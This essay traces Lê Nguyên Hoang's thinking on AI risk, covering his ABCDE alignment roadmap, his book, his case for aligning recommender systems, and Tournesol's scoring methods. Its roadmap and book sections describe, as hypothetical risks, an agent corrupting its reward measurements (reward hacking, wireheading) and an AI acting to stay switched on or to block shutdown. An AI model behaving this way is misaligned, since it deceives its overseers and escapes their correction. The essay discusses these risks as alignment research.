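# How Lê Nguyên Hoang's view of AI risk changed, 2018 to 2026

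## Hoang's background and his 2018 plan for aligning algorithms

Lê Nguyên Hoang is a mathematician and science communicator who has worked on AI safety since the late 2010s. French-speaking audiences know him mainly for his YouTube channel, Science4All. In 2018 he posted a research plan for making algorithms pursue what people want, and in 2019 he co-wrote a book on the subject and argued for AI safety among effective altruists. He later criticized large technology companies and the attention given to speculative long-term risks at the expense of harm already under way. Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which videos, posts or articles each user sees, mattered to him both before and after he began making these criticisms, so it is not obvious how far he changed his mind.

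Hoang earned an engineering degree at the École Polytechnique in France and a doctorate in applied mathematics at Polytechnique Montréal. In his thesis, *Conception bayésienne de mécanismes et quantification de l'équité* (2014), he applied Bayesian mechanism design and a measure of fairness to building personalised schedules. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that looks for rules under which people with private information do best by being honest. "Bayesian" means that the participants express their beliefs as probabilities and update them with new evidence. The 2018 plan also includes honest reporting, fairness between people and reasoning under uncertainty.

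Hoang began popularizing science before he finished his doctorate. On his Science4All profile page, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, he recalls launching the site in April 2012 for researchers to write about their work. Many friends promised articles but few delivered, so he wrote them himself. After a postdoctoral post at MIT, he moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. According to his speaker biography for AMLD, a machine learning conference there, he had worked at EPFL as a science communicator since 2016. He ran two of its YouTube channels, one of short courses and one of interviews with researchers, and also did research. Science4All had about 165,000 subscribers by the 2020 conference. A later biography at Polytechnique Insights gives more than 220,000 and refers to his time at EPFL in the past tense.

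His first book, *La formule du savoir* (2018), translated as *The Equation of Knowledge*, presents a philosophy of knowledge based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a theory in light of new data. He wrote another, *Turing à la plage*, with Rachid Guerraoui, whose EPFL laboratory studies distributed computing. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, co-author of the 2019 book, did his doctorate in the same laboratory. Researchers in that field often study how a network of machines can keep working when some of them crash or send false messages, and Hoang's writing on AI draws a good deal on this work.

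### Alignment, AGI and the long term

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want, or would want on reflection. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) aims for an agent that behaves as its user intends, and proposes learning the user's goals through interaction and then training the agent to meet them. The difference matters for recommender systems, because a platform could give every viewer exactly the videos they ask for and still contribute to an epidemic among people who never opened the site. Hoang aims for alignment in the broader sense, which includes everyone an algorithm affects, even people who disagree with one another.

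Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many of its members are longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

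Longtermism and worry about AGI are separate positions, though readers often treat them as one. Someone who expects AGI to arrive within fifteen years and go badly has enough reason to worry just for the sake of people alive today. A longtermist who thinks AGI is centuries off may work on pandemics or nuclear war instead. Existential risk does not require AGI either. In a comment from about 2020 on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, Hoang argued that YouTube's algorithm recommends some content that radicalises and angers users, that this arguably raises international tension, and that tension raises the risk of nuclear war. He conceded that the increase might not be dramatic, but said it seemed to be happening already. He offered no estimate for any step in this chain, so it works better as an illustration than as an argument about how large the risk is.

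### One recommendation, from data to reward

Hoang first posted the plan, *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*, in 2018. In the revised text of 26 February 2020, *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, he splits the alignment problem into five jobs and gives each to a character. Erin collects data, Dave infers the state of the world, Charlie scores how desirable that state is, Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice acts. The characters stand for software, and one program could do several jobs. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which Hoang and a discussion group at EPFL wrote, calls the plan the "ABCDE roadmap". The paper contains no experiments or original theorems, and Hoang calls much of it speculative.

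Hoang does not trace a single recommendation through the five stages, but his remarks about YouTube suggest an example. Suppose a viewer finishes a news report about a measles outbreak, the recommender offers an anti-vaccine video next, and the viewer watches it to the end. A system that maximises watch time would count this as a good recommendation because the viewer kept watching. Hoang's scheme would take more steps to judge it.

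Erin's data include the click, the minutes watched and the comments below the video. They should also include facts about the world outside the platform, such as vaccination rates. As an example of richer data, Hoang cites satellite images used to estimate poverty and farm output. Much of the data Erin collects online will be fraudulent or hacked. Electronic signatures can help show where data came from, and storing the data across many machines makes it harder to tamper with. Collecting all this data threatens privacy, and Hoang lists partial remedies such as differential privacy, which adds calculated noise so that nobody can learn much about one person from the results.

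Dave has to work out what the data mean. Hoang's tool is Bayes' rule:

P[T | D] = P[D | T] · P[T] / P[D]

Here T is a theory about the world and D is the data. A theory may include the claim that somebody has tampered with the data. Suppose the anti-vaccine video collected ten thousand likes in an hour, most of them from new accounts. Before seeing this, Dave thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is running a campaign of fake accounts. Such a burst has a 50% chance of appearing if there is a campaign and a 1% chance if there is none. (The numbers are invented.) The rule then gives the campaign a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%. Dave keeps the remaining 15% in his report, which lists possible worlds with a probability for each. Hoang warns that such a report might run to billions of pages, and that making it readable by humans might take too many resources. That is a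 considerable concession, since people can't easily check a report they are unable to read.

Charlie's job is the hardest to specify. She must score how desirable each of Dave's possible worlds is, including those in which more people now refuse a vaccine. People disagree about this, so she needs a way to combine their judgements, and voting theorists have proved that no method has every desirable property. Hoang asks only for scores good enough to avoid catastrophes such as severe misinformation or increased polarisation. One candidate is majority judgment, which orders everyone's scores for a given world from lowest to highest and takes the score at a chosen point q along the line, with q = 0.5 giving the median.

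In an earlier draft, he had suggested q = 0.1 to protect minorities. If 85 people in 100 give a world 7 out of 10 and the other 15 give it 1, the median is 7, while the score at q = 0.1 is 1. However, the rule protects any large enough minority, including one that objects to vaccines. Hoang called the choice of q debatable, and the 2020 text keeps only the median as its example. That text still has a second problem, since one person's 5 may not mean the same as another's. In standard utility theory, doubling all of a person's scores and adding three doesn't change what that person would choose, so the scores alone don't provide a common scale.

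Charlie must also decide which preferences to count. Hoang separates preferences from "volitions", which are what people would prefer to prefer. Someone may click on a cat video but wish they preferred a mathematics video. He wants Charlie to go further and estimate what better informed and more thoughtful versions of people would want, an idea he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. This is attractive in the measles case, because the viewer presumably wants true information about vaccines and didn't get it. But it also lets whoever builds Charlie overrule what people say they want by appealing to hypothetical selves that nobody can consult. Hoang recognises part of this problem. He expects people to find some of their better selves' conclusions repellent, and asks how an algorithm could earn their trust. One approach he mentions, learning volitions from how people compare options,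 later became the basis of Tournesol, the video-rating platform he co-founded.

Bob could simply reward Alice with the average of Charlie's scores. Hoang thinks this is probably a bad idea, because Alice might learn that corrupting the measurements is easier than improving the world. If Erin estimates vaccine refusal from what viewers write, for example, Alice could raise her reward by steering refusers away from the comment section. Researchers call this reward hacking. Even if Alice leaves the measurements alone, Goodhart's law applies: a measure stops tracking its goal once somebody optimises for it. Hoang cites a result he had obtained with El Mhamdi and Sébastien Rouault. It states that when the gap between measure and goal is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, hard enough optimisation makes measure and goal negatively correlated, so that raising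 the measure further makes things worse.

So Bob must also reward Alice for keeping Erin, Dave and Charlie reliable, and for improving them over time. One suggestion is to lower the reward when Dave reports more uncertainty, but that alone would reward Dave for merely sounding sure. Bob therefore needs an independent estimate of how well each part is working. Hoang leaves this as an open problem, and it is the least finished part of the plan. It is essentially the question of his thesis, how to write rules that reward honesty, applied to software instead of people.

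Finally, Alice receives a low reward and adjusts through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes a situation, acts, gets a reward and changes its settings to collect more reward in future. The next time somebody finishes a report on measles, she should be less likely to recommend the anti-vaccine video. Hoang calls Alice "the real danger" because she is the only one of the five who acts on the world directly. He proposes that she simulate likely consequences before choosing and ask for help when she is very unsure.

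### What "robust" covers, and who would pay for it

Hoang wanted alignment to be "robust", meaning that it should survive bugs in the code, mistaken beliefs about the world, reward hacking, biased data, unforeseen side effects, conditions unlike those in training, deliberate attacks, and moral uncertainty (doubt about what is right). One reason is scale, since an algorithm that is right 99.9999% of the time still makes thousands of errors a day if it makes billions of decisions. Average accuracy is also misleading when a system faces attackers, because they can look for the one input in a million on which it fails and submit only that.

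To handle crashes and attacks, he borrows an idea from distributed computing. He proposes using many Erins, many Bobs and so on, and combining their outputs with rules that still give sensible results when some of them are malicious. An acknowledged weakness, still unsolved in the 2020 paper, is that newcomers could behave well until they are numerous enough to take over.

Hoang also insists that safety measures must not reduce performance much. Earlier researchers, El Mhamdi among them, had proposed limiting how an algorithm may learn, in exchange for provable guarantees. Hoang replies that developers might not adopt a restriction that hurts performance, and that a safety measure is useful only if the most powerful algorithms are all subject to it. The argument is sound as long as adoption is voluntary. A law that bound every large platform would weaken it, because companies within the law's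 reach could comply without losing ground to one another. Hoang's own plan may also require a great deal of computation, as he grants, because he suggests that even a small company's algorithm should perhaps be guided by Bob's rewards, so that thousands of developers cannot each excuse themselves as too small to matter.

### When recommender systems became the reason for urgency

Hoang opens the 2020 text with an existing technology, recommender systems, and writes that their worldwide influence means alignment "has already become urgent". He says that they seem to recommend unscientific claims on subjects such as climate change to hundreds of millions of people, and seem to favour the radicalisation of many users. He and El Mhamdi used the figure at the time that about 70% of the videos watched on YouTube come from recommendations, which appears in *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap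 for beneficial AI*, EPFL's article on their 2019 book. The figure measures how much viewing comes through the algorithm, but measuring the algorithm's influence would also require knowing how many of those viewers would have found similar videos anyway.

The earlier draft argues differently. Hoang finished it on or after 20 February 2019, the date its reference list gives for his consulting some web pages. Its conclusion bases the urgency on human-level AI, to which Hoang assigns a non-negligible probability within a decade. He says that even a 1% chance would far exceed the chance of a collision with a large asteroid, and that denying it would be presumptuous given the poor record of AI predictions. This worry about AGI does not depend on longtermism, since everything in it happens within ten years. The draft leaves open the longtermist's question of how to weigh the far future against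 the near one, though Hoang suggests in a footnote that an algorithm might learn the answer from human preferences.

Even so, he was also thinking about existing algorithms. He tells readers of the draft that they need not care about human-level AI to find alignment useful, and he cites research on the spread of false news. By November 2019, when the book came out, he and El Mhamdi were telling EPFL that algorithms already in use made the problem urgent. His emphasis therefore changed sometime in 2019. These later texts are not enough to establish how much the paper Hoang first posted in 2018 emphasized recommender systems, and they are no grounds for saying that he ignored them.

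In the 2020 revision, Hoang still warned that a weak unaligned algorithm could grow into a human-level one, and recommended giving even basic self-improving programs "a seed of alignment". But he often replaced "AI" with "algorithm" and cut a long section of advice to supporters. In that section, he had urged them to separate justifiable concerns about human-level AI from "religious-sounding" versions, suggested that gaining influence in companies and governments might be worthwhile, and described Google's publication of principles for its AI research as a good first step.

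## The 2019 book and the case he made to effective altruists

Hoang and El Mhamdi wrote *Le fabuleux chantier* for readers curious about AI but without a technical background. It came out in French in November 2019, and they planned an English version called something like "The fabulous endeavour to make AI robustly beneficial". "Robustly" covers the same dangers as Hoang's roadmap, from bugs to moral uncertainty. They posted a chapter-by-chapter summary on the Effective Altruism Forum before the manuscript was due that September and asked for criticism.

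Hoang and his co-author defended three theses in the book: making AI beneficial is urgent, it is a huge challenge, and all kinds of talented people should therefore have the best possible conditions for working on it. They wrote the book to persuade readers of the third, and they hoped to recruit social scientists, legislators, lawyers and investors as well as programmers. They built most of the case for urgency on algorithms already in use, so that a reader who dismissed human-level AI could still accept the argument.

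### "AI kills"

Hoang and his co-author thought that the recommender systems of YouTube and Facebook were probably the most powerful AIs of the time. People watched over a billion hours of YouTube a day, about half an hour for each of its two billion users. A recommender that maximises attention will promote whatever holds it, and frightening rumours about vaccines or hateful posts about a minority can hold it very well. Some parents who see the rumours leave their children unvaccinated, and some people who see the posts join in violence or tolerate it. As an example of the harm from hateful posts, they pointed to Myanmar, where hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had circulated on Facebook for years before the army drove some 700,000 of them out of the country in 2017. They concluded that AI "(already) kills", as an unintended side effect.

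This is a persuasive account of how a harmless-looking objective can contribute to deaths. The number of deaths is much harder to estimate, because rumours and hatred spread long before recommenders existed, and the estimate should count only people who would have lived under a different algorithm. Hoang came closest to an estimate in 2020, when he took the World Health Organization's figure of 140,000 measles deaths in 2018 and supposed that better information could have prevented 10% of them. He described this as tens of thousands of lives, but it is 14,000, and the 10% is a guess. It may well be too high, since most people who die of measles live in poor countries, where children often miss the vaccine because they can't easily get to a clinic.

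The authors' working title was "AI kills – The fabulous enterprise to make it robustly beneficial". They admitted that the first two words were clickbait, promised to print the subtitle in especially large type, and had added a section to the first chapter apologising for the title. Some forum readers still objected. One argued that a milder title would attract fewer but better informed readers, with less risk of turning AI safety into a political quarrel. Another thought the book personified AI too much, arguing that an AI is only a function that makes predictions from its inputs. The authors replied that their critics had convinced them, and dropped the phrase. The book's blurb still included a version of it, the claim that badly processed information kills.

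Independent reviews of the finished book are hard to find. *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), Avis d'experts' listing for a broadcast about the book, gives the authors' major concern as the "superintelligence" that AI will "doubtless soon become", which is a far stronger claim than they had made.

### The 1% forecast and other ideas from AI safety

They had claimed that human-level AI had at least a 1% chance of arriving by 2025. They called this estimate very conservative and based it on surveys of experts, the record of past expert predictions and some theoretical considerations. They thought 1% was enough to justify extreme worry.

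AI did not match humans across most intellectual tasks by 2025, but this is only weak evidence against the estimate of at least 1%. Suppose a critic had put the chance at 1 in 10,000. An estimate of 1% implies a 99% probability of what happened, and the critic's estimate implies 99.99%, so the outcome favours the critic by a factor of about 1.01. Had human-level AI arrived, it would have favoured the 1% estimate by a factor of 100. Because "at least 1%" is compatible with 5% or 30%, no single outcome could refute it. A better test would be to collect several hundred forecasts made at 1% and count how many came true. One could also check whether the surveys and the experts' record support the number. Whether 1% justifies extreme worry is a separate question, which depends on how bad the outcome would be and how much anyone could do about it in advance.

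The book also explains several ideas that AI safety researchers had developed with AGI in mind. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent AI need not have good goals. Instrumental goals are useful for many different ends. For example, gaining resources and staying switched on would help an AI achieve almost any goal. The authors inferred that getting an AI's objective right is nearly necessary and sufficient for making a powerful AI robustly beneficial.

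Wireheading is a form of the reward hacking that Hoang feared in his roadmap, and the authors compared it to a person taking drugs. They repeated his proposal to reward an AI for protecting and improving its own reward mechanism, and called the design of such rewards perhaps the most critical and most neglected problem in the field. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's term for the better-informed preferences that the roadmap also aimed at. The authors preferred it to people's declared preferences because human moral judgements are biased and inconsistent. Their primitive example was the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They acknowledged that it was unsatisfactory because it covers one narrow kind of dilemma and its participants were a skewed sample of humanity.

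They applied these ideas to YouTube where they could. They argued that anyone who wanted to switch off its recommender would probably have to persuade much of the board. They also suggested that an off switch could be a flaw, because a hacker or a drunk or blackmailed engineer might use it. El Mhamdi told EPFL that millions of people already can't turn off their smartphones, because the apps have learned how to keep them attached. The comparison is loose, because someone who can't put down a phone has a problem of self-control, whereas AGI researchers worry about a machine that acts to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

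### A friendly attitude to technology companies

The authors did not think anyone could slow AI progress by much, because the financial and political incentives were too strong. AI could also bring large benefits in areas such as healthcare and energy. In a reply on the forum, they said there was a compelling argument that fighting AI progress is morally wrong, and an equally compelling opposing argument for people who worry about powerful AI. They preferred to make influential AIs beneficial, and cited OpenAI as arguing for this.

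They also thought a race between developers was inevitable and would limit what anyone could demand for the sake of safety. They discussed monopolies as a way to ease the race, since a monopoly can plan further ahead and may have stronger incentives to be safe. They urged companies such as Google and Facebook to "motivate, organize and coordinate" the discussion of AI ethics by sharing their ethical dilemmas and perhaps parts of their code. They added that the companies had, in a sense, already started.

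The argument about monopolies has some merit. A company without close rivals can more easily delay a product or spend more on safety, but it also risks less by doing neither. YouTube and Facebook already dominated their markets when the harms described in the book took place. They would also have had a conflict of interest in leading a discussion about the ethics of their own products. One forum reader suggested that talk of an inevitable race might speed up the race. Another thought AI safety needed more academic researchers and would gain little from becoming a hot topic in corporations.

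### Short-term alignment as a priority cause

Hoang took the argument further in *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause* (10 February 2020). He argued that effective altruists should make short-term alignment their greatest priority, whether or not they worry about AGI. He used "short-term alignment" to mean aligning algorithms already in use, above all recommender systems. He reasoned that most good causes depend on what people know, and that a handful of algorithms control the flow of information more than all humans combined.

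He argued that an aligned recommender could help with the movement's main causes. It could promote vaccination and exercise, and show donors which charities are most effective. It could show viewers how factory farms treat animals, and encourage young biologists to work on meat substitutes. It could also connect people with communities that reward intellectual honesty, whereas social media mostly reward sarcasm and offence.

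The last cause was existential risk. In early 2020, Hoang said he cared so much about short-term alignment because he saw it as the most effective way to raise the chance of aligning AGI. He argued that an aligned recommender could make long-term concerns more familiar and respectable. Present harms would also make it easier to recruit the thousands of scientists, managers and politicians whom AGI alignment would probably need, and the work would be good practice. He complained that he had met "a sort of contempt for short-term agendas" among effective altruists.

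One reader pointed out that many of these benefits came from aligning recommenders with the values of effective altruists. The average meat-eater probably doesn't want videos about animal suffering, and a socialist or a libertarian could also say that an aligned algorithm would introduce more people to their ideas. Hoang could have replied that the meat-eater would want the videos on reflection, but a socialist could say the same about videos on socialism.

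Two others asked for a comparison with rival causes. Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. Hoang answered that recommenders affect every other cause, so their scale must be at least as large as that of any other cause. This argument is too broad, since schools and newspapers also affect every other cause. The relevant measure is how much good a feasible change to the algorithm would do. Hoang said this was very hard to quantify, but offered one experiment as evidence.

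### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

Posting as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang wrote that in 2013 Facebook had removed 10% of negative posts from some users' feeds and 10% of positive posts from others'. Within a week, the first group posted more positive content and the second posted more negative content. He stressed that the intervention was minimal and that an aligned recommender could change the entire feed for much longer.

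He got the direction of the results right but several details wrong, and he did not mention how small the effects were. The study, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and covered 689,003 people. In one group, each time a user loaded the feed, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out by Facebook's software, depending on the user. In another group, the software did the same to posts containing negative words. For control groups, it left out a similar share of posts at random. Kramer and colleagues measured the percentage of positive and negative words in each person's own posts. The changes relative to the controls, in percentage points, were as follows.

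| Posts reduced in the feed | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 (d = 0.02) | +0.04 (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 (d = 0.008) | −0.07 (d = 0.02) |

The largest change is one fewer positive word per thousand. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. At a d of 0.02, a randomly chosen person from the control group would have a higher share of positive words than a randomly chosen person from the group with fewer positive posts about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

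This does not refute Hoang's argument. Kramer and colleagues also call their manipulation minimal, and they calculate that even d = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. The experiment is good evidence that changing a feed changes what people write. But it measured words typed over a single week, and Hoang needed evidence about beliefs and behaviour, such as whether people vaccinate their children or give to better charities. The experiment also can't show whether a complete redesign that ran for months would have a far larger effect or whether users would get used to it.

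Another Facebook study, *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014), produced a more impressive number. It used rainfall as a natural experiment and estimated that, for each person whose posts the rain affected directly, one or two others also changed the emotional tone of theirs. However, the study measured how friends influenced one another and did not alter how Facebook ranked their posts.

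The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting participants opt out in the 2012 experiment. For an argument about the power of platforms, Facebook's ability to run the experiment this way on nearly 700,000 people may matter more than the slight shift in their vocabulary.

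### Would changing the algorithms help?

Hoang also referred his critics to an earlier attempt to quantify the problem, Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019). They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years a year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the gain would be a million years of healthy life annually. They also guessed that solving the problem would solve 1% to 10% of AGI alignment. Vendrov had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. Hoang took this uncertainty as a sign of how neglected the subject was, though researchers may also struggle to measure an effect because it is small.

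In a comment on their post, Hoang said they had underestimated how large and neglected the problem was but overestimated how tractable it was. Whenever a platform adjusts its recommender, creators adapt their videos to exploit the change. He thought aligning recommenders might even be harder than aligning AGI, because people would have to get the objective right without an AGI to help them. He said this made it a perfect practice ground. The difficulty also weakens his claim that recommender alignment should be the top priority, since each person working on a very hard problem makes less progress. He later told readers of his February post that a near-perfect recommender was far out of reach, but that many small tweaks could help a great deal.

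The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the tweaks would help. Shah checked the evidence of harm that Vendrov and Nixon had cited and found two news articles, a paper on what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper about phones that might equally have counted against email. Without a clear problem to fix, Shah argued, nobody can be confident that a given change will do more good than harm. A recommender trained on people's considered judgements might remove all the "mindless fun" they enjoy. One that accepted requests in plain language might increase polarisation, as people used it to look for proof that their opponents are terrible. Shah also thought that working directly on AGI alignment was a better way to help with AGI. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative".

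An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender had the more basic difficulty of not knowing what "aligned" meant or how to measure it. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. If a service gives them what they say they want and more of them cancel, it is unclear which preference was real. One commenter proposed that, at a minimum, users should be better off with the recommender than without it, and said that YouTube's recommendations failed this standard by taking up more time than the commenter wanted to spend.

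These objections show that Hoang had moved too quickly from the size of recommenders' audience to the good that changing them would do, though, as Shah said, they do not show that recommenders are harmless. For example, a commenter on Hoang's February post wrote that YouTube seemed to be moving towards mainstream content, so better tools for steering recommendations might shrink the audience for effective altruism, existential risk and animal rights, which were not mainstream.

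### Three arguments for people worried about AGI

The debate resumed in September 2020 after Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media. In *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, Grimes (2020) invited forum members to discuss the film's claims. Hoang replied on 16 September with three arguments for readers who already accepted the usual reasons for worrying about AGI.

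He began with orthogonality, arguing that if the danger of an AI doesn't depend on its purpose, people who fear AGI should also fear the most sophisticated maximising algorithms, even if they only recommend videos. Hoang believed these were recommender systems, on which companies had spent far more money and computing power than on GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Linch, a forum member, objected that an AGI could by definition do everything a recommender can and more, so the case for fearing AGI could not be weaker than the case for fearing recommenders. Hoang reworded his comment and explained that people shouldn't judge an algorithm's capability by the simplicity of its task.

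That is true, but it only removes a reason for dismissing recommenders. It gives no reason to think they can plan and act across many domains, which is what makes AGI frightening. Hoang also thought recommenders might well remain the most sophisticated maximisers, but GPT-3's successors became the main concern of AI safety researchers. Another participant, ofer, made the point better by listing features that might make these systems risky, including a very wide choice of actions affecting billions of people, a financial incentive to plan over long periods, and failures that outsiders would struggle to notice.

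Hoang's second argument relied on Yudkowsky's warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". YouTube received 500 hours of new video a minute, so no human could see more than a small fraction of what its algorithm learned from. Anyone who called the algorithm unintelligent might therefore be making the mistake Yudkowsky warned about. But if nobody understands the algorithm, Hoang can't be sure that it is dangerous either. His argument is a good reason to let outside researchers study these systems, but it does little to establish how much risk they pose.

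The third argument is the strongest. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being catastrophes themselves. Hoang argued that recommenders are a major risk factor because they draw the attention of billions of people away from the most pressing problems. If everyone were following political scandals during a pandemic much worse than COVID-19, they would be less able to contain it. Hoang also contributed to a later LessWrong post, *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, which calls recommenders an "existential risk amplifier".

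This argument partly answers Pablo Stafforini, who had written in the same thread that the harms of social media were terrible but did not seem to amount to an existential threat. A risk factor need not cause extinction by itself. The argument still requires evidence that a different algorithm would lead people to pay more attention to important problems or understand them better. Stefan Schubert linked to several studies suggesting that fake news and online echo chambers were less of a problem than many people thought, but admitted not knowing the literature well. John Halstead asked whether citizens had become any less knowledgeable since social media began. Grimes could offer only a survey of trust in institutions, and wasn't sure it answered the question.

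## 2021 and 2022: Google, Tournesol and doubts that large models can be made safe

On 25 February 2021, Hoang posted *Google's ethics is alarming* on the Effective Altruism Forum to share a video about Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had jointly led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru had left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which learn to write from enormous collections of text. Fortune reported on 19 February 2021 that Google had fired Mitchell.

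Hoang wrote that Google was investing massively in AI performance while targeting employees who raised ethical concerns. He expected the company to deploy its newest models worldwide before any internal safety tests and with no possibility of an outside audit. He called this "a worst-case scenario in terms of AI Safety governance" and said even effective altruists seemed to be vastly neglecting it.

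He also complained that there was far too little social or legal pressure to slow the AI race. In the 2019 book, he had treated the race as inevitable and hoped that companies would lead the discussion of ethics. As len.hoang.lnh, he had welcomed the growing ethical debate inside large technology companies, and in 2020 he took their recent measures as a sign that outsiders could persuade them to do more. By February 2021, two people who had led that debate at Google no longer worked there.

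### Did Google fire Gebru?

The two sides agree on much of what happened. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru told Megan Kacholia, a vice-president at Google Research, that she would resign after a transition period if the company would not address her concerns. Google answered that it would not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation immediately. It also said that an email she had sent to an internal mailing list was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

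Gebru says Google fired her. She told MIT Technology Review that Kacholia had ordered her to retract the paper or take the authors' names off it, and that nobody would explain what was wrong with it. She sent a six-page reply and got back a request to confirm that she had complied. Google then cut off her corporate account, and she learned from members of her team that she no longer worked there.

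Gebru had set conditions for staying and had offered to leave later, but Google chose to end her employment at once, so neither "resigned" nor "fired" describes her departure very well.

One commenter on Hoang's post thought that his video reduced both departures to punishment for criticising AI. Google had said that the paper overlooked recent research on reducing bias in language models. Gebru had told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because it made no difference, and Google alleged that Mitchell had shared company correspondence with outsiders. Gebru answered the complaint about missing research by pointing out that the paper had 128 citations and that she had sought comments from people who built such models and people who might disagree with her.

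Another commenter called the video sensationalist. Hoang had said that Google fired Gebru but hadn't mentioned the company's version, and he had compared Google's responsibility for searches that lead to bad medical advice to Boeing's for plane crashes. A third commenter didn't want Google's researchers to be afraid of speaking out, but doubted that the founders of the ethics team had been the right people for the job.

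Hoang should have given Google's side. But his concern about audits doesn't depend on who was right about the departures, since Google could have had good reasons for both and still have released its models without outside scrutiny. His claim that nobody cared is weaker. *Google démantèle son éthique (et tout le monde s'en fout...)* (Space_e_man, 2021) apparently reproduces the description of his French video, which claims that the public, the media, the technology industry and academia had completely ignored the affair. But by 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. The complaint fits effective altruists better, as Hoang's post drew only five comments, mostly about whether the video was fair.

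### How Tournesol turns comparisons into scores

Hoang was already building Tournesol, an alternative to letting companies decide what to recommend. He told VentureBeat that it came out of five years of discussions with colleagues at EPFL. He and a few friends spent a year developing the platform in their spare time, and in April 2021 they founded a non-profit association to support it.

In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) started from the principle that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on uncontrolled data, because anyone who can tamper with the data can change what the algorithm does. They therefore set out to build a large public database of human judgements from accounts they had some reason to trust. They hoped it would become the foundation for any safe large-scale algorithm, including language models.

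A contributor chooses two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more people should see. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as how reliable or entertaining they are. Hoang and colleagues preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because people use marks differently. For example, if only very rigorous viewers rate a mathematics video, it may get a lower mark for reliability than a sloppy video rated by lenient viewers.

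The software then has to infer a score for each video. In 2021, it used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If a contributor's scores for videos A and B are θ_A and θ_B, the probability of preferring A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The software finds the scores that make the comparisons most likely, while keeping each person's scores fairly close to everyone else's.

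This model was designed for either/or choices, so it treated a slider left in the middle as no information, even though the contributor meant that the two videos deserved similar scores. Hoang and colleagues pointed out this flaw themselves. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement that Tournesol has used since September 2023. A slider in the middle now draws the two scores together, and a slider halfway to one end implies a gap of about 1.8 if there is no other evidence.

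Tournesol then combines different people's scores for the same video. Suppose five contributors give it 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The mean is 3.2 and the median is 3. If a malicious sixth contributor gives it 1,000, the mean jumps to about 169, while the median rises only to 3.5. A score moves the mean more the further it is from the rest, but every contributor pulls on the median with equal force, so 1,000 moves it no more than 5 would. Hoang and colleagues call this "one voter, one unit force". In the 2021 version of Tournesol, the combined score approached the median as the number of contributors grew.

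A median doesn't help much against someone with a thousand accounts. Tournesol therefore gives full trust to people with email addresses that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as those of the World Health Organization, and lets them vouch for others. Everyone else has limited influence. If 20 fully trusted people have publicly compared a video and a thousand fake accounts then compare it too, the fake accounts get at most four votes in total.

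Tournesol has also replaced the median with a 20% quantile, the score that about a fifth of the voting power falls below, to favour videos that nearly everyone thinks are good over videos that divide people. But a large enough minority, here about a fifth of the votes on a video, can keep a sound video's score low, as with the similar rule in the earlier draft of Hoang's roadmap. The software also pulls each result towards zero, so one fully trusted person's vote can move a video by at most about 10 points at this stage, on a scale from −100 to 100.

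The roadmap had left open how to put different people's scores on a common scale. In 2021, an account named after Hoang's channel tended to push the slider much further than another active contributor on similar videos. Tournesol now adjusts for this by comparing pairs of contributors on videos both have scored. It uses up to 100 of the most active trusted contributors as the reference, so a small group sets the scale for everyone else. Hoang and colleagues had expected young, technically minded men to be overrepresented on the platform.

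By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. That is a lot for a volunteer project but tiny next to YouTube, which receives as much new footage in under twenty minutes if those videos average fifteen minutes each. Mozilla's page for the Tournesol browser extension, which puts the platform's recommendations on YouTube's home page, lists 1,916 Firefox users. The forum user alenoach, who is interested in recommendation algorithms, thought Tournesol had fairly mature software but was struggling to reach a larger audience.

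Hoang and colleagues tested their scoring on simulated users and reported that several active contributors liked the new version. They did not test whether people who follow the recommendations end up better informed, the evidence Hoang's critics had asked for in 2020.

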